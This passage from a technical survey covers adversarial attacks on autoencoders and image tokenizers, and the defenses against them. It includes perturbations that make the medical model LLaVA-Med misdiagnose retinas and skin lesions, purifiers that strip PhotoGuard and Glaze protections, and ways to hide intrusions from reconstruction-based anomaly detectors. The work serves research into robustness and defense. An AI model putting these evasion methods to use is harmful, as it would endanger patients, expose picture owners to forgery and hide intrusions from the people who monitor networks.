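Large displacement does not always cause damage either. On VQ-16, the full attack moved the embeddings about twice as far as the control, yet the token AUC was 0.836 compared with 0.864. Distances also cannot be compared between tokenizers, because each has its own latent scale. Displacement explains the harm within MedITok and UniTok better than the flip rate does, but it does not predict which tokenizer will fail.

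Bhagwatkar and colleagues had already seen signs that token flips alone matter little. Even when their label-free attack failed to fool FuseLIP at 4/255, it changed on average about 125 or 126 of the 128 tokens that TiTok uses to encode each image. Zhang, Mi and colleagues found that random noise changed 56% of the tokens in one speech tokenizer, and argue that a later model may still recover the meaning if the underlying embeddings stay stable. But resistance to noise is a poor guide to resistance to attack. StableToken, a tokenizer designed to keep its tokens stable in noise, scored 91.0 on a spoken-command task with clean audio and 89.5 with noise, but 27.9 under their attack.

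The clearest demonstration uses LLaVA-Med, a medical model that answers questions about images and, in this test, reads them through MedITok. Loughzali and colleagues altered the images using only MedITok's weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table covers only questions about image type and body part that the model answered correctly before the attack. Budgets are again on the scale from −1 to 1, so 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to four levels on the 0–255 scale.

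| Budget | Full attack: tokens flipped | Full attack: displacement | Full attack: answers still correct | Control: tokens flipped | Control: displacement | Control: answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% | 99.5% | 24.9 | 96% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% | 65.1 | 13% | 99.9% | 32.2 | 97% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 71.3 | 1% | 100% | 38.6 | 98% |

The attack flipped almost all the tokens even at the smallest budget, so the flip rate cannot explain why accuracy fell sharply at larger budgets. Random noise at the largest budget flipped 75% of the tokens, but 98% of the answers were still correct.

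The attack also changed diagnoses. At the largest budget, the model reported disease in all seven healthy retinas that it had previously judged correctly, and missed it in three of ten diseased ones. It called all six malignant skin lesions benign. These counts are small, and the test used only 20 images of each kind. The researchers left out the pneumonia question because the model answered "no" for every chest X-ray even without an attack.

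### Why six defenses were not enough

Loughzali and colleagues then tried six defenses:

- adding random noise to the pixels;
- adding noise before the codebook lookup and taking a majority vote over many draws;
- fine-tuning the encoder on altered images;
- fine-tuning the decoder so that it produces plausible images even from altered codes;
- combining encoder fine-tuning with the noisy lookup;
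- fine-tuning both the encoder and the decoder.

The table shows AUC under the label-free attack at 8/255. The fifth defense is missing because its token AUC differed from that of encoder fine-tuning alone by less than 0.013.

| Defense | MedITok, decoded image | MedITok, tokens | UniTok, decoded image | UniTok, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.947 | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.903 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.104 | 0.856 | 0.409 |
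| Pixel noise | 0.889 | 0.828 | 0.902 | 0.835 |
| Noisy lookup | 0.719 | 0.105 | 0.843 | 0.410 |
| Encoder fine-tuning | 0.720 | 0.125 | 0.847 | 0.653 |
| Decoder fine-tuning | 0.869 | 0.104 | 0.890 | 0.409 |
| Both kinds of fine-tuning | 0.870 | 0.125 | 0.900 | 0.653 |

Pixel noise recovered most of the lost accuracy on these two tokenizers but almost none on VQ-16 and FSQ. Decoder fine-tuning improved the decoded images, but it cannot protect a classifier that takes the tokens as input, because that classifier never uses the decoder. The noisy lookup failed on the tokens, probably because the noise is centred on the embedding that the attacker has already moved. A majority vote then mostly selects the cell the attacker moved the embedding into. Against the attack that uses labels, the noisy lookup left an AUC of 0 on every tokenizer.

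These figures come from attacks computed on the undefended tokenizers. When the researchers instead attacked the fine-tuned models directly, using straight-through gradients, the AUC on decoded images, which had been between 0.858 and 0.996, fell to about 0 on every tokenizer except FSQ. Encoder fine-tuning had resisted the kind of attack used in training, but not a different attack that the researchers had held out.

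This result is much worse than the 50.1% that UniTok kept after the label-free training of Bhagwatkar and colleagues. Differences in the encoder fine-tuning could explain the gap. Loughzali and colleagues used 128 images and reused altered copies computed in advance, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained on ImageNet and computed a fresh attack at every step. The medical experiment therefore shows that a small amount of fine-tuning is not enough, but leaves open whether the method would work with more data.

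The noisy lookup is the only one of the six with a mathematical guarantee. It guarantees that an answer will not change within a certain distance, but not that the answer is correct. For FSQ, at least 98% of answers on chest X-rays and retina photographs carried this guarantee, yet accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

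## Attacks on systems that rely on an autoencoder

Many systems include an autoencoder, and an attack on it can make the whole system fail. Image editors based on latent diffusion pass a photograph through an encoder, so people have tried to protect their pictures from editing by attacking that encoder. Anomaly detectors flag inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, so an intruder tries to keep the reconstruction error low.

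Protective patterns disrupt the editing model the owner designed them for. In a March 2026 test, however, cleaning the protected pictures with a retrained encoder or another editing model removed much of the effect. There is less evidence on detectors, and the strongest recent results assume an intruder who does not know about the defense.

### Hiding a photograph from an image editor

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj et al., 2023) proposes PhotoGuard, in which the owner of a photograph adds a faint pattern before posting it so that later edits look unrealistic. Technically, the owner is the attacker and the forger's editing software is the target.

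The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5. To edit a photograph, it starts from a noisy version of the photograph's code instead of pure noise, and a text prompt guides the noise removal. PhotoGuard's encoder attack solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert E(x+\delta)-z_{\text{targ}}\rVert^2$$

where $z_{\text{targ}}$ can be the code of a plain grey image. This is a latent-space attack with a grey target. If it succeeds, the diffusion network receives the code of a grey rectangle instead of the photograph. The budget was 16/255, four times the 4/255 at which Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked image tokenizers.

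The prompt still has an effect, though. When the researchers asked for a wedding scene with two men, the editor still drew wedding suits, but with visible flaws. Their stronger diffusion attack therefore targets the whole editing process $f$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert f(x+\delta)-x_{\text{targ}}\rVert^2$$

Here $x_{\text{targ}}$ is the picture that the owner wants the editor to produce, such as a grey image. The diffusion attack made the wedding suits disappear, but it needs far more computation than the encoder attack because it sends gradients back through every round of noise removal, instead of through one network once per step. This exhausted the 40 GB of memory on the researchers' largest graphics card, so they used only a few rounds.

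The table compares edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far apart the statistics of two sets of images are, and structural similarity is 1 for identical images. Good protection results in a high FID and a low structural similarity.

| Pattern added to the photograph | FID | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
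| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

The encoder attack achieved a little over half of the diffusion attack's gain in FID over random noise. These figures come from only 60 edits, too few for FID to be reliable. The test also favoured the owner, because a forger could keep trying new random seeds until one worked. For each photograph, the researchers looked for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the original, then reused that seed on the protected version.

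### Collapsing the encoder's output

In *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024), Guo, Lei and colleagues also attacked only the VAE encoder, which holds 3.39% of the editing model's parameters. Posterior collapse is a training failure in which a VAE's encoder gives every input the same uninformative distribution. Their attack causes something similar for a single image by minimizing

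$$\frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2}{v}-1+\ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

This is the KL divergence between the encoder's output and a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $v$. The owner needs no target image and does not have to guess the prompt.

Guo and colleagues set $v$ to $10^{-8}$. For a coordinate with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the fraction contributes about 50 million to the loss and the logarithm about −7. In practice the attack just shrinks the code towards zero, so it is very similar to PhotoGuard's encoder attack with an all-zero code as the target. Guo and colleagues attribute their results to the shape of the KL divergence, but they illustrate that shape at $v=1$, where the logarithm matters much more. The choice of target probably explains most of the difference from PhotoGuard.

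They tested 1,000 photographs with five prompts, such as adding snow or imitating a watercolour. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the perceptual distance between edits of protected and original photographs was 0.60 to 0.64 with their method, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 with PhotoGuard. On FID, their method beat all four rival protections only for the snow prompt.

The owner can also reverse the objective and push the code away from the prior. The edited images then stay closer to the original photograph and have marks that look like a watermark. In one example, the editor failed to add snow when asked.

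Patterns computed on the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also disrupted versions 2.0 and XL, and again ranked first among the methods tested. But the published comparison does not show how much damage any method did, because it rescales each measure so that the best method scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Version 2.0 is also an easy test because, according to Guo and colleagues, its VAE is essentially a fine-tuned copy of version 1.5's.

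### Removing the pattern

A successful attack on the encoder increases the reconstruction error, which anyone with the autoencoder can measure. If a protected photograph has the same code as a grey image, the decoder returns something grey and the error is large, whereas an ordinary photograph comes back nearly unchanged.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, used this trace to remove the protection, a step called purification. Starting from the protected image $x_p$, the forger searches for a similar image $x'$ that the autoencoder reconstructs well:

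$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert x'-D(E(x'))\rVert^2+\alpha\,\max\big(d(x',x_p)-\Delta,\,0\big)$$

Here $d$ is a perceptual distance, $\Delta$ is the distance allowed without penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The forger needs the autoencoder but does not have to know how the owner made the pattern.

The researchers tested the method on Glaze, a tool that shifts the codes of an artist's works towards another style so that a model fine-tuned on them learns the wrong style. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 works per artist and checked whether the artist's style was among a classifier's top three guesses for the generated pictures. The success rate was 90.8% with the original works, 42.5% with protected works and 87.0% after purification. On a second classifier, purification raised the rate from 42.9% to 82.3%, while strong JPEG compression raised it to 67.6%.

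The gains on PhotoGuard were smaller. For 80 photographs of faces, purification raised the structural similarity between edits of protected and original images from 0.41 to 0.49, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.52. Cao and colleagues conclude that protection against editing is even more fragile than protection against style copying, because simple processing is enough to weaken it.

They also tried an adaptive version of Glaze, which searches for a pattern that misleads the encoder but still allows an accurate reconstruction. Purification still restored the success rate to 81.9%. The two goals conflict because the protection works by distorting the image's encoding, and a distorted encoding tends to produce an inaccurate reconstruction.

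### Whether protection disrupts editing at all

The tests above measure how much a protective pattern changes the edit. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (June 2025), Tang, Ayambem and colleagues tested whether the edit still follows the prompt. They edited protected and original pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five random seeds, and used two automatic scores to measure how well each result matched its prompt. Some prompts changed a few words of a photograph's caption, while others described an unrelated scene. The table shows how often the protected picture's edit matched the prompt at least as well as the original's.

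| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, prompt close to the caption | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard, unrelated prompt | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard, change of artistic style | 78% | 68% |
| Mist, change of artistic style | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze, change of artistic style | 54% | 57% |

These figures would be about 50% if the patterns had no effect, so protection often made the editor follow the prompt more closely. Random noise had the same effect as PhotoGuard's pattern. Tang and colleagues explain that protection makes a picture's code noisier, and a diffusion editor replaces noisy regions with new content guided by the prompt.

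This finding is compatible with PhotoGuard's results, because an edit can match the prompt without keeping the person recognizable or preserving anything else from the original photograph. An edit that shows a stranger in the requested scene would score well but be useless to someone forging a picture of a particular person. The finding is more damaging for changes of style, where following the prompt is most of what the user wants. But Tang and colleagues tested only direct editing, and Glaze is mainly meant to stop a model from learning a style through fine-tuning.

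### When the editor uses a different encoder

The owner must choose a protective pattern before posting the picture, while the forger can choose the editing software afterwards. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this imbalance in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, using six protections and 2,100 editing tasks. They computed every pattern against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

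The protections still worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0. For PhotoGuard, the FID between edits of protected and original pictures was 69.9 on version 1.5 and 67.5 on version 2.0, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that patterns transfer between related encoders.

The researchers then built two purifiers:

- **VAE-Trans** passes the picture through the editor's own autoencoder with a retrained encoder. Training added random noise to about 2,000 ordinary images and taught the new encoder to give each noisy image the code that the original encoder gives the clean one. This took about an hour on one consumer graphics card.
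- **EditorClean** uses a different editing model, FLUX.1-fill-dev, with a small amount of extra training. It adds light noise to the picture and instructs the model to reproduce the same scene without the noise. Each picture takes about a minute.

Neither purifier needs protected pictures for training or any information about the protection. The next table shows the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between edits of the treated picture and edits of the original, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. A rise of 3 means the squared error has halved. DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint are designed to protect against editors that redraw part of a picture. The last column shows the effect of each treatment on an unprotected picture.

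| Treatment before editing | PhotoGuard | DiffusionGuard | AdvPaint | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 15.2 | 13.8 | – |
| JPEG compression | 16.4 | 18.4 | 16.9 | 22.2 |
| IMPRESS | 14.3 | 15.9 | 13.7 | 20.8 |
| VAE-Trans | 16.9 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 17.6 |
| EditorClean | 17.5 | 19.3 | 19.4 | 19.6 |

The last column matters because purification itself alters a picture. After EditorClean, a picture protected with AdvPaint gives nearly the same result as an unprotected one, so almost none of the protection remains. With PhotoGuard, a gap of about 2 remains. PhotoGuard is also among the most visible of the six protections, with a perceptual distance of 0.46 between the protected pictures and the originals. Adding more noise before EditorClean raised PhotoGuard's PSNR to 18.3, and halving the owner's perturbation budget to 8/255 closed the gap almost completely.

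VAE-Trans is the most direct test of a changed encoder, and it brought images protected by PhotoGuard to within 0.7 of unprotected ones. A protective pattern tuned to one encoder therefore loses most of its measured effect on another encoder trained to ignore noise. Developers can train a VAE to resist such noise for unrelated reasons, which would weaken the protections even if no forger tried to defeat them.

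IMPRESS did worse in Zhao and colleagues' tests than in its own paper, and sometimes produced worse edits than no treatment. They attribute this to errors that build up as IMPRESS repeatedly encodes and decodes the picture. They also submitted protected pictures to five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and report edits as good as those of unprotected pictures, but they support this with example images and no measurements.

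Matching the pattern to the forger's software gives the owner only partial protection. When Zhao and colleagues computed PhotoGuard patterns against Step1X-Edit, a newer transformer-based editor, the editor produced badly distorted edits of the protected pictures. EditorClean then cut the FID from 118 to 57.

### What protection remains

An attack on the encoder still protects a picture if the forger uses the expected model, or a closely related one, and does not purify the picture first. It therefore works against careless users of older open models but not against anyone who runs a purifier, and even ordinary JPEG compression removes part of the effect. *BlurGuard* (2025) tests protections more strictly than most earlier work, scoring each on its worst result across seven purification methods.

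Newer protections target parts of the editor other than the encoder. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) studied two current editors, Flux Kontext and FIBO, whose transformers process the photograph and the instruction together. Its protective pattern makes the transformer attend almost entirely to the photograph instead of the instruction, so the editor tends to return a copy. Edits succeeded 81.4% of the time on unprotected pictures, 43.0% with the best earlier method and 24.0% with the new one. The earlier methods adapted to these editors included PhotoGuard's encoder attack, so edits succeeded at least 43.0% of the time on average against it. To make the pattern, the photograph's owner needs the weights of the editor's early layers.

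Picture owners cannot get the weights of commercial editors. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *MIRAGE* that earlier protections, including PhotoGuard, rarely worked against GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok. They made pictures that trigger the provider's content filter, so the service refuses to edit them whatever the prompt. This worked more than 88% of the time on all three services. It still mostly worked after ordinary image processing, but the researchers say complete protection against forgers who purify the picture with open models is an unsolved problem. The method also depends on the provider not correcting its filter.

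Picture owners' main disadvantage is having to guess which software a forger will use, and cooperation from providers would remove it. Salman and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers offer a service for protecting pictures and train later models to respond to the same patterns. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes one such design, GuardDoor, which builds the protection into an encoder that the provider controls. This would not stop a forger who runs an open model without that protection.

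### Detectors that rely on reconstruction error

An anomaly detector trains an autoencoder on normal data only, such as a factory's usual sensor readings, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Here the attacker wants an accurate reconstruction. In principle, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta\in C}\;\lVert (x+\delta)-D(E(x+\delta))\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the abnormal input and $C$ is the set of changes that the attacker can make without undoing the attack. An image attacker can alter any pixel, but an intruder may control only a few sensors, and altered network traffic must still do its job.

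Suppose two sensors normally show the same value, and the autoencoder stores their average and outputs it twice. It reconstructs a reading of (1, 9) as (5, 5), and the squared error of 32 triggers an alarm. If an intruder caused the 9 and can falsify the other sensor's reading, they can change the 1 to a 9, which reduces the error to zero.

The same autoencoder would reconstruct (1000, 1000) perfectly, even if no normal reading ever exceeded 10. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear autoencoders can fail in this way and reports similar failures in nonlinear ones on tabular and image data. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an input is normal, even when nobody is attacking the detector.

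*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) is an early demonstration of such an attack, using data from two water distribution systems. The attacker trained an autoencoder on normal operating data and used it to disguise the readings. On one dataset, the share of attacks the detector caught fell from 60% to 14%. The attacker did not need to know the detector or the physics of the water system. These results do not show how newer detectors would perform.

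### Catching disguised network traffic

Network intrusion detectors work the same way, with an autoencoder trained on harmless traffic. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, July 2026) tests two ways to catch traffic that an intruder has disguised. It uses an existing attack that alters only the timing of packets, not their addresses or sizes. The traffic came from UQ-IoT, a collection recorded from real household devices such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers, and included three kinds of hostile activity.

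Their first check measures the share of the reconstruction error that falls on the timing values, rather than the error's total size. This share should be unusually high if an intruder has manipulated the timing. On cameras it averaged about 4% for unaltered traffic and 32% for altered traffic, and the check raises an alarm at 16%. The other check uses a second, small autoencoder trained only on normal timing, and flags traffic whose timing that autoencoder reconstructs badly.

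| Check | Windows of traffic tested | Altered windows caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the error | 78,116 | 99.7% | 2 |
| Separate timing model | 2,684 | 98.6% | 1 |

In both tests, half of the windows were altered. For two kinds of hostile activity on one smart light bulb, the check on the location of the error did much worse than its average, catching only 28% and 24% of altered windows. It missed 111 of the 39,058 altered windows in the whole test, so these two cases can include no more than about 150 altered windows.

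The high detection rates apply to an intruder who does not know about the checks. Both checks measure timing because the researchers knew the attack changes it. An intruder could alter other fields or optimize against the checks directly, but Bunzel and Siwakoti leave such adaptive attacks to future work. They tested only one family of attacks on one dataset, and they expect other networks to need new thresholds.

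The threat posed by the disguised traffic is also unclear. When the researchers saved it to a file and read it back, rounding and the need to keep packets in order removed most of the disguise, and the original detector's scores returned almost to their earlier level. They tested the check on the location of the error only on traffic that had not been saved and reread. Their description of the attack is inconsistent. They write that it makes hostile traffic look normal, which requires a lower reconstruction error, but their formula and one of their plots show the error rising. If the error did rise, the original detector would have become more likely to raise an alarm, and the study would provide little evidence about successful evasion.

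Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to translate a language model's internal activity into readable concepts, are also fragile. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, May 2025) showed that small changes to the input altered the concept readings while barely affecting the model's own activity.

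## Defenses against input and latent perturbations

A developer can defend an autoencoder by training it to react less to small changes, or by repairing its latent codes before the decoder uses them. Most published defenses reduced the damage in their developers' own tests, usually on small images. One defense repairs the codes by random sampling. A later attack on it did up to twice as much damage as the best earlier attack, but still less than the damage on the undefended model.

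### Noisier codes through a stronger penalty

*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto et al., 2019) traced the vulnerability of VAEs to two weaknesses. A small change to the input may move the latent code a long way, and a small change to the code may alter the output a lot. Both are likely if the encoder adds almost no noise, because the VAE can then act as a lookup table in which codes only 0.01 apart represent a cat and a car. If the encoder adds noise of 0.1 to every code, the decoder can't tell those codes apart, so training has to give neighbouring codes to similar images.

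A larger KL weight $\beta$ makes the codes noisier but quickly degrades the reconstructions. Willetts and colleagues therefore raised the weight on only one part of the KL penalty, the total correlation:

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of a single coordinate. The penalty is zero if the coordinates are independent. On celebrity photographs with $\beta=10$, the resulting model, $\beta$-TCVAE, had noisier codes than an ordinary $\beta$-VAE and lost less quality.

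In latent-space attacks on images of shapes, chairs and faces, the attacker matched the target's code less closely as $\beta$ rose, but this protection often weakened at very large $\beta$.

Other researchers could not reproduce a consistent benefit from $\beta$-TCVAE. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) tested models with a single level of latent variables and scored the similarity of their reconstructions before and after an attack, where 1 means identical. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, $\beta$-TCVAE scored 0.52 on clothing images and a plain VAE scored 0.59. On digits, both scored 0.70, and $\beta$-TCVAE scored higher only when the limit was 0.2 (0.46 versus 0.36).

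### The Seatbelt-VAE

Willetts and colleagues also applied the penalty to hierarchical VAEs, which have several levels of latent variables and reconstruct images more accurately. Their first attempt used a simple hierarchy, in which each level generates the one below it. It failed because the decoder receives only the bottom level, so an attacker needs to control only that level.

In their Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder reads every level. Training maximizes the usual VAE objective minus

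$$(\beta-1)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z^L)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z^L_j)\Big)$$

where $z^L$ is the top level. With one level, this is the same as $\beta$-TCVAE.

They attacked all levels at once with two latent-space objectives and one output-space objective, running 500 attacks of each type per model. At the largest $\beta$, the attacker's final KL loss on chairs and faces was about ten million times higher. That figure exaggerates the protection, because the KL divergence divides by the target's variance and can become enormous when that variance is small. The negative log-likelihood of the target image, which depends on the decoder's output, only doubled.

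The researchers also trained classifiers on the codes and on the reconstructions, then attacked the VAE with a target image from a different class. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Data and classifier input | VAE | $\beta$-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, codes | 72% → 15% | 69% → 46% | 78% → 57% |
| House numbers, reconstructions | 67% → 13% | 64% → 36% | 67% → 41% |
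| CIFAR-10, codes | 57% → 16% | 49% → 26% | 48% → 39% |
| CIFAR-10, reconstructions | 44% → 7% | 42% → 32% | 41% → 34% |

The Seatbelt-VAE kept the most accuracy in every row, although on CIFAR-10 codes it started nine points below the plain VAE. All the attacks used the same penalty on the size of the change, which does not force an attacker to use a fixed budget. Willetts and colleagues noticed that the optimizer hardly moved away from the original image when attacking the Seatbelt-VAE. They took this as a sign of robustness, but the optimizer could also have been stuck. NVAE, which had the most severe vanishing gradients in the GRILL experiments, is also a hierarchical VAE, but those experiments did not include the Seatbelt-VAE.

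### How much noise helps

Camuto and colleagues worked out how the encoder's noise protects a reconstruction. For an original input $x$ and a change $\delta$, let $z_\delta$ be the random code of the altered input and $\mu(x)$ the mean code of the original. The VAE is $r$-robust to $\delta$ if

$$P\big(\lVert D(z_\delta)-D(\mu(x))\rVert\le r\big)>\tfrac12$$

The robustness margin $R$ is the size below which every change to $x$ meets this condition. For small changes, they proved that

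$$R\ge\frac{\min_i\sigma_i\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\lVert J_\mu\rVert_F}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction lands within $r$ when nobody has altered the input. $J_\mu$ is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%.

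The proof assumes a worst-case decoder, which gives good outputs on one side of a flat boundary in the latent space and bad outputs on the other. If 90% of the random codes fall on the good side, the mean code is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. To make bad outputs as likely as good ones, the attacker has to move the mean to the boundary, and the Jacobian limits how far a given change to the input can move it.

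More noise therefore raises the bound at first, but too much lowers it. Suppose the Jacobian norm is 2. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and $p=90\%$, the bound is 0.064. If raising the standard deviation to 0.3 lowers $p$ to 80%, the bound rises to 0.126. If raising it to 1 lowers $p$ to 55%, the bound falls to 0.063. Once $p$ drops below 50%, the VAE fails the test even without an attack.

In experiments on digits, Camuto and colleagues added a constant of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to every standard deviation, and the measured margins grew each time. They also showed why a larger $\beta$ has a similar effect. The best encoder for a given decoder is

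$$q(z|x)\propto p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$$

so a larger $\beta$ flattens the influence of the image on the code. If an image would fix one coordinate to within 0.1 at $\beta=1$, the standard deviation at $\beta=10$ is about 0.3. Raising $\beta$ also shrank the encoder's Jacobian. Penalizing the Jacobian directly worked less well because it degraded the images the VAE generated.

The bound relies on a linear approximation of the encoder and assumes that the attack shifts only the mean. It also depends on quantities that a developer can measure only after training. Methods other than noise can also provide robustness. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the variational formulation itself, and report that an adversarially robust autoencoder with deterministic codes performed better on both generation and robustness.

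### A certificate chosen before training

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, built VAEs whose robustness a developer can set in advance. They limit the networks' Lipschitz constants, the most that each can stretch any change. Let $a$ be the decoder's constant and $b$ that of the encoder's mean, and fix the standard deviations at a vector $\sigma$. For any input, the reconstruction then stays within $r$ of the original reconstruction with probability of at least $p_0$, provided that

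$$\lVert\delta\rVert\le\frac1b\sqrt{(1-p_0)\Big(\frac ra\Big)^2-4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}$$

The argument has four steps:

1. The decoder stretches distances by at most $a$, so the two reconstructions are within $r$ of each other whenever their codes are within $r/a$.
2. The input change moves the mean code by at most $b\lVert\delta\rVert$, and both codes also contain random noise. Their average squared distance is therefore at most $b^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2+4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$.
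3. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds a threshold with a probability of at most its average divided by the threshold. The codes are therefore more than $r/a$ apart with a probability of at most $(b^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2+4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2)/(r/a)^2$.
4. Setting this probability to $1-p_0$ and solving for $\lVert\delta\rVert$ gives the certified radius.

A second bound, based on the exact shape of the noise distribution, sometimes gives a larger radius, and the certificate uses the larger of the two. Unlike a test against known attacks, the certificate also holds for attacks not yet invented.

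To enforce the limit, each layer uses a weight matrix adjusted during training to preserve lengths and an activation function that never stretches distances, then multiplies its output by a constant. In a three-layer network with a limit of 8, that constant is 2 per layer.

Barrett and colleagues trained small fully connected VAEs with 10-number codes on digits and clothing. They used $r=8$ and $p_0=0.5$, and plotted the certified radii without listing them. Putting their settings into the formulas, with $\lVert\sigma\rVert=0.06$ and the same limit on the encoder and decoder, gives these radii:

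| Limit on each network | Certified radius | Change per pixel if spread evenly (in steps of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.5 |

These guarantees are weak. A typical MNIST digit is only about 9 away from an all-black image in Euclidean distance, so a reconstruction that moves by 8 may have lost most of the digit. Under the certificate, the reconstruction can also move further than that up to half the time. A smaller $r$ or a higher probability requires a smaller radius or tighter limits on the networks.

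Under maximum damage attacks, the models' measured margins always exceeded the certified radii, and on average they were larger than those of a standard VAE. However, the method made reconstructions worse. Limits below about 5 damaged them too much, while limits above about 10 gave little more robustness than a standard VAE. The method also spread the codes far from the prior, so samples drawn from the prior were poor until the researchers raised the KL weight.

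### Training on the worst nearby input

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* that the VAE objective constrains the encoder only at the training data, so an image slightly different from a training image can get a badly wrong code.

Their smooth encoder, like the later label-free fine-tuning of tokenizers, trains on the small change that moves each image's code furthest, and learns to give the altered image a similar code. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) uses a similar penalty:

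$$\beta_{\text{robust}}\;\max_{x'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x')\big)$$

where $x'$ ranges over the allowed alterations of $x$. The same method gives the ordinary KL penalty a small weight, because a large one can limit what the code expresses. That is the opposite of what Willetts and colleagues did with the total correlation.

*Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) describes a related model, AVAE, which aims to make the encoder consistent with the decoder, so that encoding a reconstruction gives a code similar to the original. Its training does not rely on a separate search for altered images.

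Kuzina and colleagues collected published results for these models on coloured digits. The table shows how often a classifier correctly identified the digit from its code, at different limits on the change per pixel.

| Model | No attack | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 100% | 4% | 2% | 261 |
| Smooth encoder trained at 0.1 | 94% | 89% | 2% | 1,372 |
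| Smooth encoder trained at 0.2 | 95% | 92% | 87% | 1,375 |
| AVAE | 97% | 88% | 55% | 1,372 |

The protection was strong but ended abruptly, and the encoder trained at 0.1 did no better than a plain VAE at 0.2. It is unclear how much the defenses reduced reconstruction quality. The reported reconstruction errors of the smooth encoders and AVAE are about five times the plain VAE's, but Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the published figures and had contacted the earlier researchers. The evaluation methods may also have differed.

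### Making Stable Diffusion's encoder robust

These models are all small, but the approach also works on a widely used image encoder. Lee, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to produce SRL-VAE (*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, April 2025). They retrained only the encoder so that existing diffusion networks could still use its codes. Lu and Chen's latent adversarial training instead updates only the decoder.

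Each training step starts with a ten-step output-space attack with a budget of 8/255. The encoder then learns to reduce the error between the reconstruction of the altered image and the clean original. A further term, the originality loss, keeps the codes of unaltered images close to those of the original encoder:

$$\lVert\mu-\mu_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2+\lVert\log\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2$$

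Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 images, which is one pass through the data.

The first four rows of the table measure reconstructions of unaltered images, where a higher PSNR and a lower FID are better. The last three rows show the FID between edits of protected photographs and edits of the originals, so a lower value means the protective pattern affected the encoder less.

| Test | Original encoder | SRL-VAE |
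|---|---|---|
| COCO, PSNR | 23.68 | 24.46 |
| COCO, FID | 8.79 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet, PSNR | 23.53 | 24.48 |
| ImageNet, FID | 3.71 | 3.09 |
| Edits protected by PhotoGuard, FID | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Edits protected by Mist, FID | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Edits protected by Glaze, FID | 86.4 | 57.3 |

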